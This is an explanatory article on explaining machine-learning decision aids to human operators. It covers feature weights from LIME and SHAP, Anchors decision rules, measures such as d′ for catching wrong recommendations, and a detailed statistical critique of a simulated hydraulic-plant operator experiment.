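# Feature weights, decision rules and the detection of wrong machine-learning recommendations

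## The two kinds of explanation and how catching an error is measured

A machine-learning decision aid is a program that learns from past cases and recommends an answer to a new one. The operator is the person who sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. A bank's aid might recommend refusing a loan, and a loan officer decides whether to refuse it. An aid in the control room of a hydraulic plant might recommend a diagnosis, and the person on shift decides whether to act on it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments on people working with such aids and finds tasks ranging from loan approval to chest X-rays and the prediction of reoffending. Full automation of such work raises safety, ethical and legal worries, while people without an aid can be inaccurate, so organisations combine people and aids.

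Every machine-learning aid is sometimes wrong. An operator is a safeguard only if they reject some of the wrong recommendations, and each right one they also reject reduces the benefit. Many aids therefore display reasons for their recommendations. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) name two forms as the most common in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Feature weights show how much each feature (an input the model uses, such as an applicant's income or a sensor reading) contributed to a particular recommendation. A decision rule is an IF-THEN statement giving conditions under which the model makes that recommendation.

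Either kind of explanation could help because people usually know things about their field that the model lacks. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argued that this knowledge lets people reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. One of their examples is a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A model's dependence on that number would be hard to spot from its predictions alone, but a list of reasons that included "patient ID" would reveal it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also considered the opposite effect, that people may take an explanation as a general sign of competence and so accept more wrong advice. They added that if an aid's errors are random, with no pattern a person could recognise, an operator can do no better than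 to accept everything from an aid that is better than the operator on average and nothing from one that is worse.

### One loan refusal, displayed three ways

Take a loan applicant with an income of €42,000, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 45%, meaning that 45% of the income goes on repaying debts. (All the loan figures here are invented.) The bank's model converts these three features into a risk of default, and the aid recommends refusal whenever the risk exceeds 30%. The average applicant has a risk of 20%. This one has a risk of 37%, so the aid recommends refusal. As feature weights, the recommendation looks like this:

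| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 45% | 30% | +15 points |
| Income | €42,000 | €50,000 | +4 points |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0.4 | −2 points |

The contributions add up: 20 + 15 + 4 − 2 = 37. As a decision rule, the same recommendation is a single line:

IF the debt ratio is at least 40% AND income is at most €45,000, THEN refuse.

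A combined display shows the table and the rule together, so the operator can see both that the debt ratio had the most weight and that two conditions were enough for a refusal.

Suppose the applicant paid off a car loan last month and the credit file is out of date. The true debt ratio is 28%, which would have led the model to compute a risk of 20% and the aid to recommend approval. The recommendation to refuse is therefore wrong, but the table and the rule are both faithful explanations because they match what the model computed. An operator who knows the loan was paid off can find the debt ratio in either display and has good reason to reject the recommendation. An operator who doesn't know this will see no sign of the error on the screen.

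### Where feature weights come from

The bank's model in the example is linear, which makes the arithmetic easy. With income in thousands of euros, it is

risk = 13 − 0.5 × income + 1 × debt ratio + 5 × missed payments.

Each contribution is the model's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The debt ratio contributes 1 × (45 − 30) = 15, and income contributes −0.5 × (42 − 50) = 4.

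Most models in use have no such coefficients to read off. LIME, the method Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, gets around this by treating the model as a black box and fitting a simple linear model to its behaviour near one case. Applied to the loan, it would run roughly as follows. The software generates a few thousand variations on the applicant and asks the model for its output on each. It then weights the variations by their closeness to the real applicant and fits a linear model *g* that minimises

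$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

Here *f* is the bank's model, *x* the real applicant, *z* a variation and *D* the distance between *x* and *z*. The width σ sets how quickly a variation's weight falls with distance. The coefficients of *g* are the feature weights the operator sees on the screen. LIME caps the number of features in *g*, so there are a handful of these weights instead of hundreds.

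This is an approximation, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's output curves sharply even near the case, there may be no faithful straight-line fit. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit on the generated variations and showing the user that estimate.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from a problem in game theory: how to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The players are the features and the payout is the distance between the model's average output and its output for this case. To find the contribution of feature *i*, SHAP compares the expected output with and without knowledge of that feature, for every subset *S* of the other features, and averages the differences:

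$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

*F* is the full set of features, and *f*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. With the fraction in front, the formula averages how much feature *i* changes the output when the features are added one at a time, across every possible order. Three features have six orders. If the features are independent of each other, the debt ratio adds 15 to the linear loan model's output in all six, so SHAP reproduces the table above exactly.

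The order in which features are added matters when they interact. Lundberg and Lee use a toy sickness score that equals 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, adding fever first moves the score from 0 to 5, and adding cough then moves it from 5 to 2, so fever gets +5 and cough gets −3. Adding cough first swaps the two numbers. The average is (5 − 3)/2 = +1 for each symptom, and the two contributions sum to the score of 2, as they should. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the score between the symptoms, the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME.

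For an operator looking for errors, a feature's contribution may not equal the change in score from correcting that feature, because the contribution is an average over the orders in which features are added. In the toy example, suppose the thermometer is broken and the patient has no fever. Subtracting the fever's +1 from the displayed score of 2 suggests a corrected score of 1, but the actual corrected score is 5.

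Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of additive weights meets three conditions together: the contributions sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it at least as much as before. LIME with its usual settings does not guarantee these conditions, so its weights may not add up to the output. SHAP's weights are difficult to compute exactly, and a common shortcut treats the features as independent, even though income and debt, for example, are related.

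### Where decision rules come from

The simplest source of a rule is a decision tree, a model made of nested yes-or-no questions. If the bank had used a small tree, the two questions on the applicant's path might have been whether the debt ratio is at least 40% and whether income is at most €45,000. Answering yes to both would lead to "refuse", and joining the two conditions with AND gives the rule in the example. The rule is automatically faithful because the model makes its decision by following that path, although a deep tree yields a rule too long to read at a glance. Developers sometimes train a tree to imitate a more complicated model, and then its rules are only as faithful to that model as the imitation is.

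For models that aren't trees, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed a search for rules that "anchor" a prediction: as long as the conditions hold, changes to the other features almost never alter the model's output. Two quantities govern the search. The precision of a rule is the share of generated cases satisfying the rule for which the model gives the same output as for the original case. Coverage is the share of all generated cases that satisfy the rule. In symbols, for a rule *A*, an original case *x* and a generated case *z*:

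$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ satisfies }A\big),\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=P\big(z\text{ satisfies }A\big)$$

The search begins with an empty rule, which every case satisfies, and adds one condition at a time. At each step it samples cases to estimate which candidate rules have the highest precision, keeps the ten best and extends those. It returns the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold (0.95 in the paper) with high probability. On data from the Lending Club website, one anchor for "bad loan" was a credit score of 649 or less. For an applicant in the middle range of scores, the anchor also needed a condition on the size of the loan.

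The loan rule above passes this test. An applicant who only just satisfies it, with a debt ratio of exactly 40%, an income of exactly €45,000 and no missed payments, has a risk of 30.5% under the linear model, which is above the cut-off. Everyone else who satisfies the rule has a higher risk, so the rule's precision is 100%. If 12 in every 100 generated applicants meet both conditions, its coverage is 12%.

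Coverage is often small. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a single anchor applied on average to between 1.1% and 28.6% of new cases across three datasets and three types of model. Rules near the model's decision boundary have many conditions and apply to few cases. For one person in their income data, the model predicted a 57% chance of a high salary, and the rule needed nine conditions. A reader learns little from such a rule except that the case was close. The Alan Turing Institute also notes that Anchors cuts continuous features into bins, which can create arbitrary thresholds. The "40%" in a displayed rule may be the edge of a bin and have no special significance in the model.

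LIME, SHAP values for a single case, anchors and tree paths are local explanations, which means they explain one recommendation. A global explanation describes the whole model, for instance by ranking features by their influence across all applicants or by printing the entire tree. The two can differ and both be correct, since missed payments may matter a great deal across the bank's customers but hardly at all for someone who has none. A global display is also the same for every case, so it can show an operator a general weakness of the model but cannot identify the applicant with the outdated credit file.

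### What the displays leave out

Feature weights give no thresholds. A reader can't tell from the +15 beside the debt ratio how low the ratio would have to be for the recommendation to change. At 38% the risk would be exactly 30%, and the aid would stop recommending refusal. The reader also can't tell which other applicants the weights apply to. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with two film reviews. A reader who learned from the LIME display for one review that the word "not" counts as positive would be wrong about the second.

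A rule gives clear limits but doesn't show the relative importance of its features. The loan rule, for example, doesn't show that the debt ratio pushed the risk up nearly four times as much as income did. An operator who reads the threshold "at least 40%" may also wrongly suppose that 39% would have meant approval. At 39%, the model would have put this applicant's risk at 31%, and the aid would still have recommended refusal. The rule's conditions are sufficient for the recommendation but needn't be necessary, so the rule doesn't tell the operator what the model will do when they aren't met.

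A combined display fills some of these gaps but not the most important one here, because neither format contains any information on whether the recommendation is correct. The term "precision" can obscure this. An anchor with 95% precision matches *the model's own output* 95% of the time, so a model that is wrong about a whole class of applicants can have perfectly precise rules for them. For the same reason, predicting a model's output from an explanation is a different skill from catching the model's errors. Ribeiro and colleagues gave their 26 test users the prediction task, which is known as forward simulation.

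### Four outcomes, and why one score isn't enough

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Accepting a wrong recommendation is overreliance, rejecting a right one is underreliance, and rejecting a wrong one is a correct rejection. Suppose two people each receive 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, on a question with two possible answers, such as approve or refuse. Person A accepts 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones. Person B accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones.

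| Recommendation | Response | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (80) | Accepts | 76 | 64 |
| Right (80) | Rejects (underreliance) | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong (20) | Accepts (overreliance) | 17 | 10 |
| Wrong (20) | Rejects (correct rejection) | 3 | 10 |

Agreement, the share of recommendations accepted, is 93% for A and 74% for B. A is also more accurate. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation means choosing the right answer, so A is correct 76 + 3 = 79 times and B is correct 64 + 10 = 74 times. Yet A caught only 3 of the 20 errors, while B caught 10. Somebody who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have caught no errors and still been correct 80% of the time, more often than either A or B.

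Overall accuracy favors acceptance whenever the aid is more accurate than the person, not only in this example, and aids in experiments often are more accurate. In the study by Alufaisan and colleagues, only 14 of the 200 participants who saw the aid's predictions did better than the aid. The score also treats all mistakes as equally serious. A makes seven more overreliance errors than B and twelve fewer underreliance errors, so B is the better operator if missing an error is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as rejecting a good recommendation. For a missed fault in a plant, the ratio could be far higher.

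Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported decision accuracy and 8 reported agreement. They object that neither measure shows whether people relied on the aid when they should have. A score for appropriate reliance can also mislead if it pools right and wrong advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations had made people somewhat more likely to accept advice, which helps mostly when the advice is right.

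### Discrimination and d′

What separates B from A is discrimination: how well a person tells wrong recommendations from right ones, apart from any general readiness to accept or refuse. The usual measure is d′ (read "d-prime"), from signal detection theory, a framework for describing how anyone or anything picks out a signal from noise. Imagine that every recommendation leaves the operator with some impression of soundness. Right recommendations leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the operator accepts whatever clears a personal cut-off. *d′* is the distance between the two group averages, in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it for aided decisions. It comes straight from the two acceptance rates:

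d′ = z(share of right recommendations accepted) − z(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve: 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. For A, d′ is 1.64 − 1.04, or about 0.61 when calculated from unrounded values. For B, it is 0.84 − 0, or 0.84. A person who accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is.

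The criterion *c* measures the general readiness to accept and is minus the average of the same two *z* values. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses it for this purpose, with negative values for people inclined to accept. A's criterion is −1.34 and B's is −0.42. Suppose the two groups of impressions follow normal curves of equal width. With A's criterion and B's own discrimination, B would then accept about 96% of the right recommendations and 82% of the wrong ones, and would score about 80%. So A's lead in accuracy came from a lower cut-off, even though B was better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related argument that evaluations of decision aids should report how an aid shifts people's cut-offs, since similar performance can conceal different strategies.

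*d′* can change a lot with a single answer when there are few wrong recommendations. If A had caught 4 of the 20 errors instead of 3, A's *d′* would have been 0.80 instead of 0.61. It also cannot be calculated for people who accept everything, because *z* of 100% is infinite. A standard correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies to a different task, adds half a case to each count of acceptances and one to each total. With 80 right and 20 wrong recommendations, the correction gives somebody who accepted all 100 a *d′* of about 0.52, even though accepting everything is no evidence that they can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Anyone comparing displays should therefore look at the two raw acceptance rates as well.

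### Measures that need a first answer

Acceptance rates do not show whether a recommendation changed the operator's mind, because an operator who agrees with a correct recommendation may have already held that view. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants answer before and after seeing the advice, and count only the cases in which the first answer differs from the advice.

Relative AI reliance measures how often a person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1. For example, if a loan officer would have approved the applicant with the outdated credit file, and approves even after the aid wrongly recommends refusal, the case raises relative self-reliance.

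In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with or without LIME highlights on the words. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Without highlights, then, people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, which is about equally often. The researchers take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it looks mostly like a general reluctance to change answers. With highlights, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time, so they did switch more often when the advice was right.

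These measures exclude much of the data. Each participant judged 16 reviews, half of them with wrong advice, and first answers were right a little over half the time, so each person's ratio is based on about four reviews. The procedure also differs from ordinary work, where a loan officer, for example, sees the recommendation on opening the file.

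## Operator experiments on a simulated hydraulic plant

*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G., 2021) compared feature weights with decision rules by giving the same people the same task with each. At the University of Toronto, 24 chemical engineering students were asked to diagnose the parts of a hydraulic system, with the aid's recommendation visible from the start. Each student worked with no explanation, feature weights, a decision rule and a combined display, and 8 of the 48 recommendations were wrong. None of the displays made a statistically significant difference to anything the researchers measured. But the experiment was small, and its results on correct rejection are compatible with anything from some harm to a large benefit.

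Rajabiyazdi and colleagues began from conflicting evidence. In some earlier experiments, information about how an automated system works improved people's performance and brought their trust closer to how reliable the system was. In another, participants performed worst when they had explanations, although they reported understanding the system better. The researchers expected local explanations to help people judge whether a particular recommendation is correct.

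### The ARDAS simulator

The students used the Automated Reliability Decision Aid System (ARDAS), a "micro-world", or simplified computer version of a workplace in which researchers can decide what goes wrong and when. It simulates condition-based maintenance, in which technicians repair or replace a part when its sensor readings suggest trouble instead of on a fixed date. Quispe G., Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Machine Learning-Based Micro-World Platform for Condition-Based Maintenance*, proposed ARDAS as an open-source platform because researchers had very few systems on which to test explanations of machine learning with people. According to Rajabiyazdi's slides, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, ARDAS is based on open data from a hydraulic system with a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator (a vessel that stores fluid under pressure). The experiment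 left out the accumulator. Each of the other three could be working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing.

The original model was a random forest, which combined the answers of thousands of decision trees. It had 68 features: the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the readings from each of 17 sensors. (Skewness and kurtosis describe the shape of a distribution.) Nobody could check 68 numbers for every recommendation, so the researchers chose five features for each component. They used only sensor means, and picked those that had a lot of influence in the original model and made sense to a process engineer.

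The researchers then did part of the model's job themselves, using a Wizard of Oz technique, in which participants take the researchers' output to be the machine's. Each component kept the same five features throughout, but each trial had its own local weights. The researchers calculated each weight from how far the feature's reading lay past a threshold, relative to the threshold's size. To get the recommended state, they used these weights to average probabilities based on the thresholds in the forest's trees.

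The displayed weights were calculated from thresholds rather than by LIME or SHAP, so they had none of the approximation error that those methods can introduce. If they were the weights behind the recommendation, the explanation was faithful by construction. However, Rajabiyazdi and colleagues also write that they randomised the weights and their order in the conditions that displayed them, and they don't explain how this fits with calculating the weights from thresholds.

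Every version of the screen had a diagram of the plant, a table of probabilities and up to three graphs of sensor readings over 12 hours. When a student opened a fourth graph, the earliest one disappeared, so nobody could see all five relevant readings at once. The feature-weight display added a graph of the five weights, which summed to one. The decision-rule display added an IF-THEN statement that listed the features with a weight of at least 0.2 and their thresholds, but not their weights. The combined display had both additions.

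### The task and the planted errors

Students differ in what they know about hydraulics, so the researchers gave them all the same standard. They told the students to imagine that a company had hired them as consultants, and taught them the company's procedure. A student first read the current values of the five designated features from the graphs. The student then compared each value with its threshold in a table, which gave a probability for each of the three states. Finally, the student averaged the five probabilities for each state and chose the state with the highest average. The students could use the aid's reasoning as they saw fit.

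Here is what that might look like for the cooler. (The numbers are invented, and so are the features other than cooling efficiency.)

| Feature | Normal | Minor malfunction | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil temperature | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Pressure | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Flow | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Motor power | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Cooling efficiency | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| **Average** | **38%** | **45%** | **17%** |

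The company's answer is a minor malfunction. The aid does the same calculation as the student, but weights the features. The weights are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, from the top of the table to the bottom. With these weights, a minor malfunction gets 50% and normal functioning gets 32%, so the aid and the student agree.

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues planted two kinds of error, with four trials of each. In the wrong-features trials, the aid used a feature outside the five that the company had designated. The wrong-weights trials involved "virtual sensors", quantities such as cooling efficiency that software computes from several physical sensors. Because these readings can be noisy, the company's practice was to give a virtual sensor the smallest of the five weights whenever its reading was within 0.5% of the threshold, but the aid did not follow this practice in these trials.

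In the cooler example, suppose cooling efficiency is within 0.5% of its threshold but the aid gives it a weight of 0.40, with 0.20 for oil temperature, 0.15 each for pressure and flow, and 0.10 for motor power. Normal functioning now gets 48% and a minor malfunction gets 38%, so the aid recommends "normal" for a cooler that the company would call faulty.

Each display had a block of 12 trials, two of them with wrong recommendations, so the aid was right 83.3% of the time. Participants saw the displays in one of eight orders, so that practice and fatigue would not favor one display. The students learned the task from a video and three practice trials. They worked online over two consecutive days with an experimenter present and took four and a half hours on average. They earned $15 an hour and a place in a draw for another $25, and neither depended on catching errors. Ten had worked in the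 process industry, for about two years on average.

After each trial the students rated their confidence from 0 to 5 and listed the sensors they had used, in order of influence. After each block they filled in questionnaires on workload and on trust in the aid.

### What the researchers found

The main results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio of 1.43 for feature weights means that the odds of a correct rejection were 43% higher with weights than with no explanation. The overall test is for any difference among the four displays.

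| Outcome | Overall test | Feature weights | Decision rule | Combined display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rejection | χ²(3) = 0.88, p = 0.83 | 1.43 (p = 0.42) | 1.30 (p = 0.55) | 1.43 (p = 0.42) |
| Acceptance of right recommendations | χ²(3) = 5.90, p = 0.12 | 1.61 (p = 0.07) | 0.88 (p = 0.60) | 1.19 (p = 0.48) |
| Choice of the correct state | χ²(3) = 5.27, p = 0.15 | 1.52 (p = 0.06) | 0.96 (p = 0.88) | 1.23 (p = 0.33) |

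The 1.19 in the table is a correction. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues print an odds ratio of 0.17 for the combined display, which would mean that it made people far less willing to accept right recommendations. But they also report 0.17 as the coefficient, which is in log odds. They appear to have printed the coefficient in place of the odds ratio, which is its exponential, e^0.17 ≈ 1.19.

Trust did not differ significantly between displays (F(3,69) = 0.43, p = 0.73), and neither did workload (F(3,69) = 0.40, p = 0.75) or response time (F(2.21, 50.85) = 0.67, p = 0.53). For confidence, the researchers report F(3,69) = 2.56 with p = 0.66. These are inconsistent, because an F of 2.56 with these degrees of freedom has a p-value of about 0.06. If the F is correct, the displays may have affected the students' confidence, although the result would still miss the usual 0.05 threshold. A p-value of 0.66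 would give no sign of an effect.

### Why the null result is weak evidence

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues accurately state in their conclusion that they found no evidence for the common belief that giving reasons improves reliance. In their abstract, they go further and say the study shows that disclosing the aid's reasoning "does not necessarily impact operator performance", but they have too little data on wrong recommendations to support this claim.

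With 24 students and two wrong recommendations per block, each display had only 48 trials in which a correct rejection was possible. The coefficient for feature weights was 0.35 with a standard error of 0.44, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of

$$e^{\,0.35\,\pm\,1.96\times0.44}\;=\;0.60\ \text{to}\ 3.36$$

If the students rejected half of the wrong recommendations without an explanation, the interval for the share rejected with feature weights would run from 37% to 77%. The experiment therefore can't show whether feature weights make operators miss noticeably more errors or cut the missed errors by half. The interval for decision rules is just as wide, from 0.55 to 3.07.

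The 50% is an assumption, because the paper does not report the rejection rates. The standard error offers a rough check. With 48 independent trials on each side, it can't be lower than 0.41, and it grows as the rates approach 0% or 100%. A value of 0.44 fits rates between 30% and 70%. The same reasoning suggests that students accepted 80 to 85% of the right recommendations.

A sample-size calculation shows how far the experiment was from being able to detect a modest improvement. Suppose a display raises correct rejection from 50% to 60%, and researchers want an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 0.05 level. The number of independent trials they need for each display is

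$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.25+0.24)}{0.01}\approx 385$$

The experiment had an eighth of that, 48 trials per display, so its chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% was about 17%. The rise would have to be from 50% to about 77% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The figure of 385 assumes that every trial comes from a different person. In this experiment each student contributed two wrong-recommendation trials to every display, and this could raise or lower the requirement. Some students are more careful than others. Since each careful student is careful with all four displays, a comparison within the same student removes much of that variation and fewer trials are enough. On the other hand, two answers from one student in one block tend to resemble each other, so the second adds less information than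 an answer from somebody new. With two such trials per display, the requirement becomes approximately

$$385\times(1+\rho_w-2\rho_b)$$

where ρ_w is the correlation between a student's two answers with the same display and ρ_b is the correlation between their answers with different displays. If both are 0.3, the requirement falls to about 270 trials per display, or 135 students. If students react to the displays very differently from one another, so that ρ_w is 0.3 but ρ_b is only 0.1, it rises to about 424 trials, or 212 students. Neither is anywhere near 24.

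Running more trials with the same students would be hard. Reaching 270 wrong recommendations per display with 24 students would require about 11 per student on each display. If the aid were still right five times out of six, each student would have to complete about 270 trials in all, which would take around 25 hours at the pace of the original experiment. Researchers could make the aid wrong more often, but students would soon notice and might trust it less. Experiments on rare errors generally have this problem, because a more realistic error rate produces fewer observations of the behavior that matters most.

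### A recalculation that uses all four displays

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues compared each type of explanation with no explanation, so each comparison used only half of the data. The average effect of adding feature weights can be estimated from all of the data, because students saw weights in two of the four blocks (alone and in the combined display) and not in the other two. Comparing those two pairs of blocks gives 96 wrong-recommendation trials on each side instead of 48. The average effect of adding rules can be estimated in the same way.

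The table below shows the results of that calculation, which is not in the paper. The calculation uses the printed coefficients and assumes that the four displays' estimates were independent and about equally precise. As a check, the same method gives 0.85, 6.3 and 5.6 for the three overall tests, close to the published 0.88, 5.90 and 5.27.

| Outcome | Adding feature weights: odds ratio (95% interval) | Adding a decision rule: odds ratio (95% interval) |
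|---|---|---|
| Correct rejection | 1.25 (0.68–2.29) | 1.14 (0.62–2.10) |
| Acceptance of right recommendations | 1.46 (1.03–2.07) | 0.81 (0.57–1.15) |
| Choice of the correct state | 1.39 (1.03–1.88) | 0.89 (0.66–1.20) |

On this calculation, feature weights seem to have made students more willing to accept right recommendations, for example from 82% to 87%, and so to choose the correct state more often. The evidence is slight because the lower ends of both intervals are barely above 1, the two outcomes overlap heavily since most recommendations were right, and nobody planned this comparison in advance. There is no similar evidence for rules.

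The interval for correct rejection is still wide, extending from 40% to 70% for a starting point of 50%. But with feature weights, the estimates for both acceptance of right recommendations and correct rejection rose. If the explanation had simply made people accept more recommendations, right or wrong, correct rejection would have fallen.

Adding the two effects on the log-odds scale gives a measure of discrimination similar to *d′*. The ratio of the odds of accepting a right recommendation to the odds of accepting a wrong one was about 1.8 times as large with feature weights (interval 0.9 to 3.7) and about 0.9 times as large with rules (interval 0.5 to 1.9). Both intervals include 1, so both results are compatible with no change in discrimination, but if the experiment favors either format, it favors feature weights.

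### The students could find the answer without an explanation

The experiment's design also made any benefit harder to see, because a student who followed the company's procedure did not need to know anything about the aid's reasoning. In the cooler example, the student averages the five rows of the table, gets "minor malfunction", sees that the aid recommends "normal" and rejects the recommendation without learning that the aid gave too much weight to cooling efficiency. In every condition, the screen showed all the information needed to follow the procedure.

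An explanation could therefore have helped only the students who skipped the procedure or made a mistake in it. Asking students to list the sensors they had used probably reduced the number who skipped it. The researchers asked for this list partly to make sure that nobody was choosing states at random. An explanation that pointed directly to the problem might have saved time for students who followed the procedure, but response times did not differ between displays.

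Few real operators have such a fallback. A loan officer can't recompute an applicant's risk of default by hand, and an engineer can't average the output of thousands of trees. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues partly recognise this problem, writing that participants might have benefited more from the explanations if the experiment had not restricted the model's features so heavily. They also wonder whether complex models suit this kind of controlled experiment. If the model had used 68 features and students had been unable to work out the answer themselves, the explanation would have been their main source of evidence about the aid, although it would also have been much harder to read.

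The experimental conditions also favored explanations, because the students knew things that the aid apparently did not, namely which five features the company allowed and how it treated noisy virtual sensors. Ribeiro and colleagues expected explanations to help in this situation. Every student had received the knowledge needed to recognise the errors, unlike a loan officer who hasn't heard about the paid-off car loan.

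The procedure may also have led careful students to reject some correct recommendations. The students took a plain average and the aid took a weighted one, and the two can disagree even when the aid has followed company practice. Suppose cooling efficiency in the example is far enough from its threshold that the aid can legitimately give it a weight of 0.40. The aid would recommend "normal", but a student who calculated the plain average correctly would still get "minor malfunction". Rajabiyazdi and colleagues do not mention checking for such cases. If any occurred among the 40 trials in which the recommendation counted as correct, students who rejected it because of their calculation would have appeared underreliant.

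### Which display could have revealed which error

The researchers do not report rejection separately for the two planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether one display suited one kind of error. But how the displays were built determines what a student could have seen in each. The following analysis is based on that construction and is not an experimental finding.

| Planted error | No explanation | Feature weights | Decision rule |
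|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong features | Nothing on screen identifies the feature | The feature's name appears if it is among the five heaviest | The feature's name appears if its weight is at least 0.2 |
| Wrong weights | Nothing on screen gives the weights | The order of the weights is visible | The virtual sensor appears if its weight is at least 0.2, but its exact weight does not |

Feature weights were well suited to detecting both errors. A student who remembered the five designated features for the cooler could spot a name in the list that didn't belong. To detect a wrong-weights error, the student had to notice that a virtual sensor was not at the bottom of the list and then check whether its reading was within 0.5% of the threshold. The graph of weights did not show the threshold, so the student had to go back to the table of probabilities.

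Either error could be missing from the decision rule. Five weights that sum to one average 0.2, and the rule left out every feature with a weight below that. A feature that the company did not allow could have had a weight of 0.15 and not appeared in the rule. A virtual sensor that should have had the smallest weight but had the third largest could also have been left out.

That gap is probably less serious than it looks, because an error in a feature with a small weight is unlikely to change the recommendation. In the cooler example, if the other four features share the remaining weight equally, the recommendation changes from "minor malfunction" to "normal" only when cooling efficiency has a weight above 0.28. A weight that large would put cooling efficiency in the rule. A feature with a small weight can still change the recommendation when two states are nearly tied, and the paper does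 not give the weights in the eight wrong trials.

A more important difference is the amount of reasoning that the rule required. For the faulty cooler recommendation, it would read something like this:

IF cooling efficiency is above its threshold AND oil temperature is below its threshold, THEN normal.

Nothing in that line looks wrong. To detect the error, a student has to know that the rule lists only features with a weight of at least 0.2, and then work out that a feature with a fifth of the total weight can't have the smallest of five weights unless all five are equal. The student then has to check the reading against the threshold, although the rule makes this easier by printing the threshold next to the feature's name. In the graph of weights, the same feature would be the tallest bar.

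The combined display showed both the feature weights and the decision rule, so a student could see from the weights that cooling efficiency ranked too high and from the rule what its threshold was. On this analysis, it should have worked at least as well as feature weights alone, unless the extra material distracted people. The odds ratios for correct rejection are 1.43 for weights, 1.43 for the combined display and 1.30 for rules. This order matches the prediction, but with standard errors of 0.44, the differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

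Pooling the two kinds of error could also have hidden a real benefit. If a display raised correct rejection of one kind from 50% to 70% and left the other at 50%, the pooled rate would rise from 50% to 60%, an improvement that takes about 385 independent trials to detect. Analyzing each kind separately would have been more informative in principle, but each student had only four trials of each kind, spread across four displays, which left an average of 24 observations per cell.

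A repeat of the experiment could address most of this fairly easily. The trials with wrong recommendations would include errors that only the weights reveal and errors that only the rule reveals, such as a threshold set at an implausible level. The students would know enough to recognise the errors but would have no procedure that gives them the answer. The report would give the acceptance rates for right recommendations and for each kind of error, separately for each display.

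### Normative and contrastive explanations in a similar task

Another experiment from the same laboratory, published by Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, had a more positive result. It also had 24 participants working with a machine-learning aid for maintaining a hydraulic system, but the explanations were of a different type.

In the usual sense of the terms, a normative explanation shows what is typical of the answer the aid recommends, and a contrastive explanation shows why the aid recommends that answer rather than another. If the aid recommends "minor malfunction" for a pump, a normative explanation might show the readings that pumps with a minor malfunction usually have, so that the operator can compare them with this pump's readings. To explain why the aid didn't recommend "failure", a contrastive explanation might show how this pump's readings differ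 from those of pumps that were failing.

Gentile reports in *Publications*, a web page with short accounts of this research, that normative explanations reduced decision time and participants' perceived workload. When the researchers added contrastive explanations, participants also became better at distinguishing right recommendations from wrong ones. They could have improved by accepting more right recommendations, rejecting more wrong ones, or both, so this result does not by itself establish that correct rejection increased.

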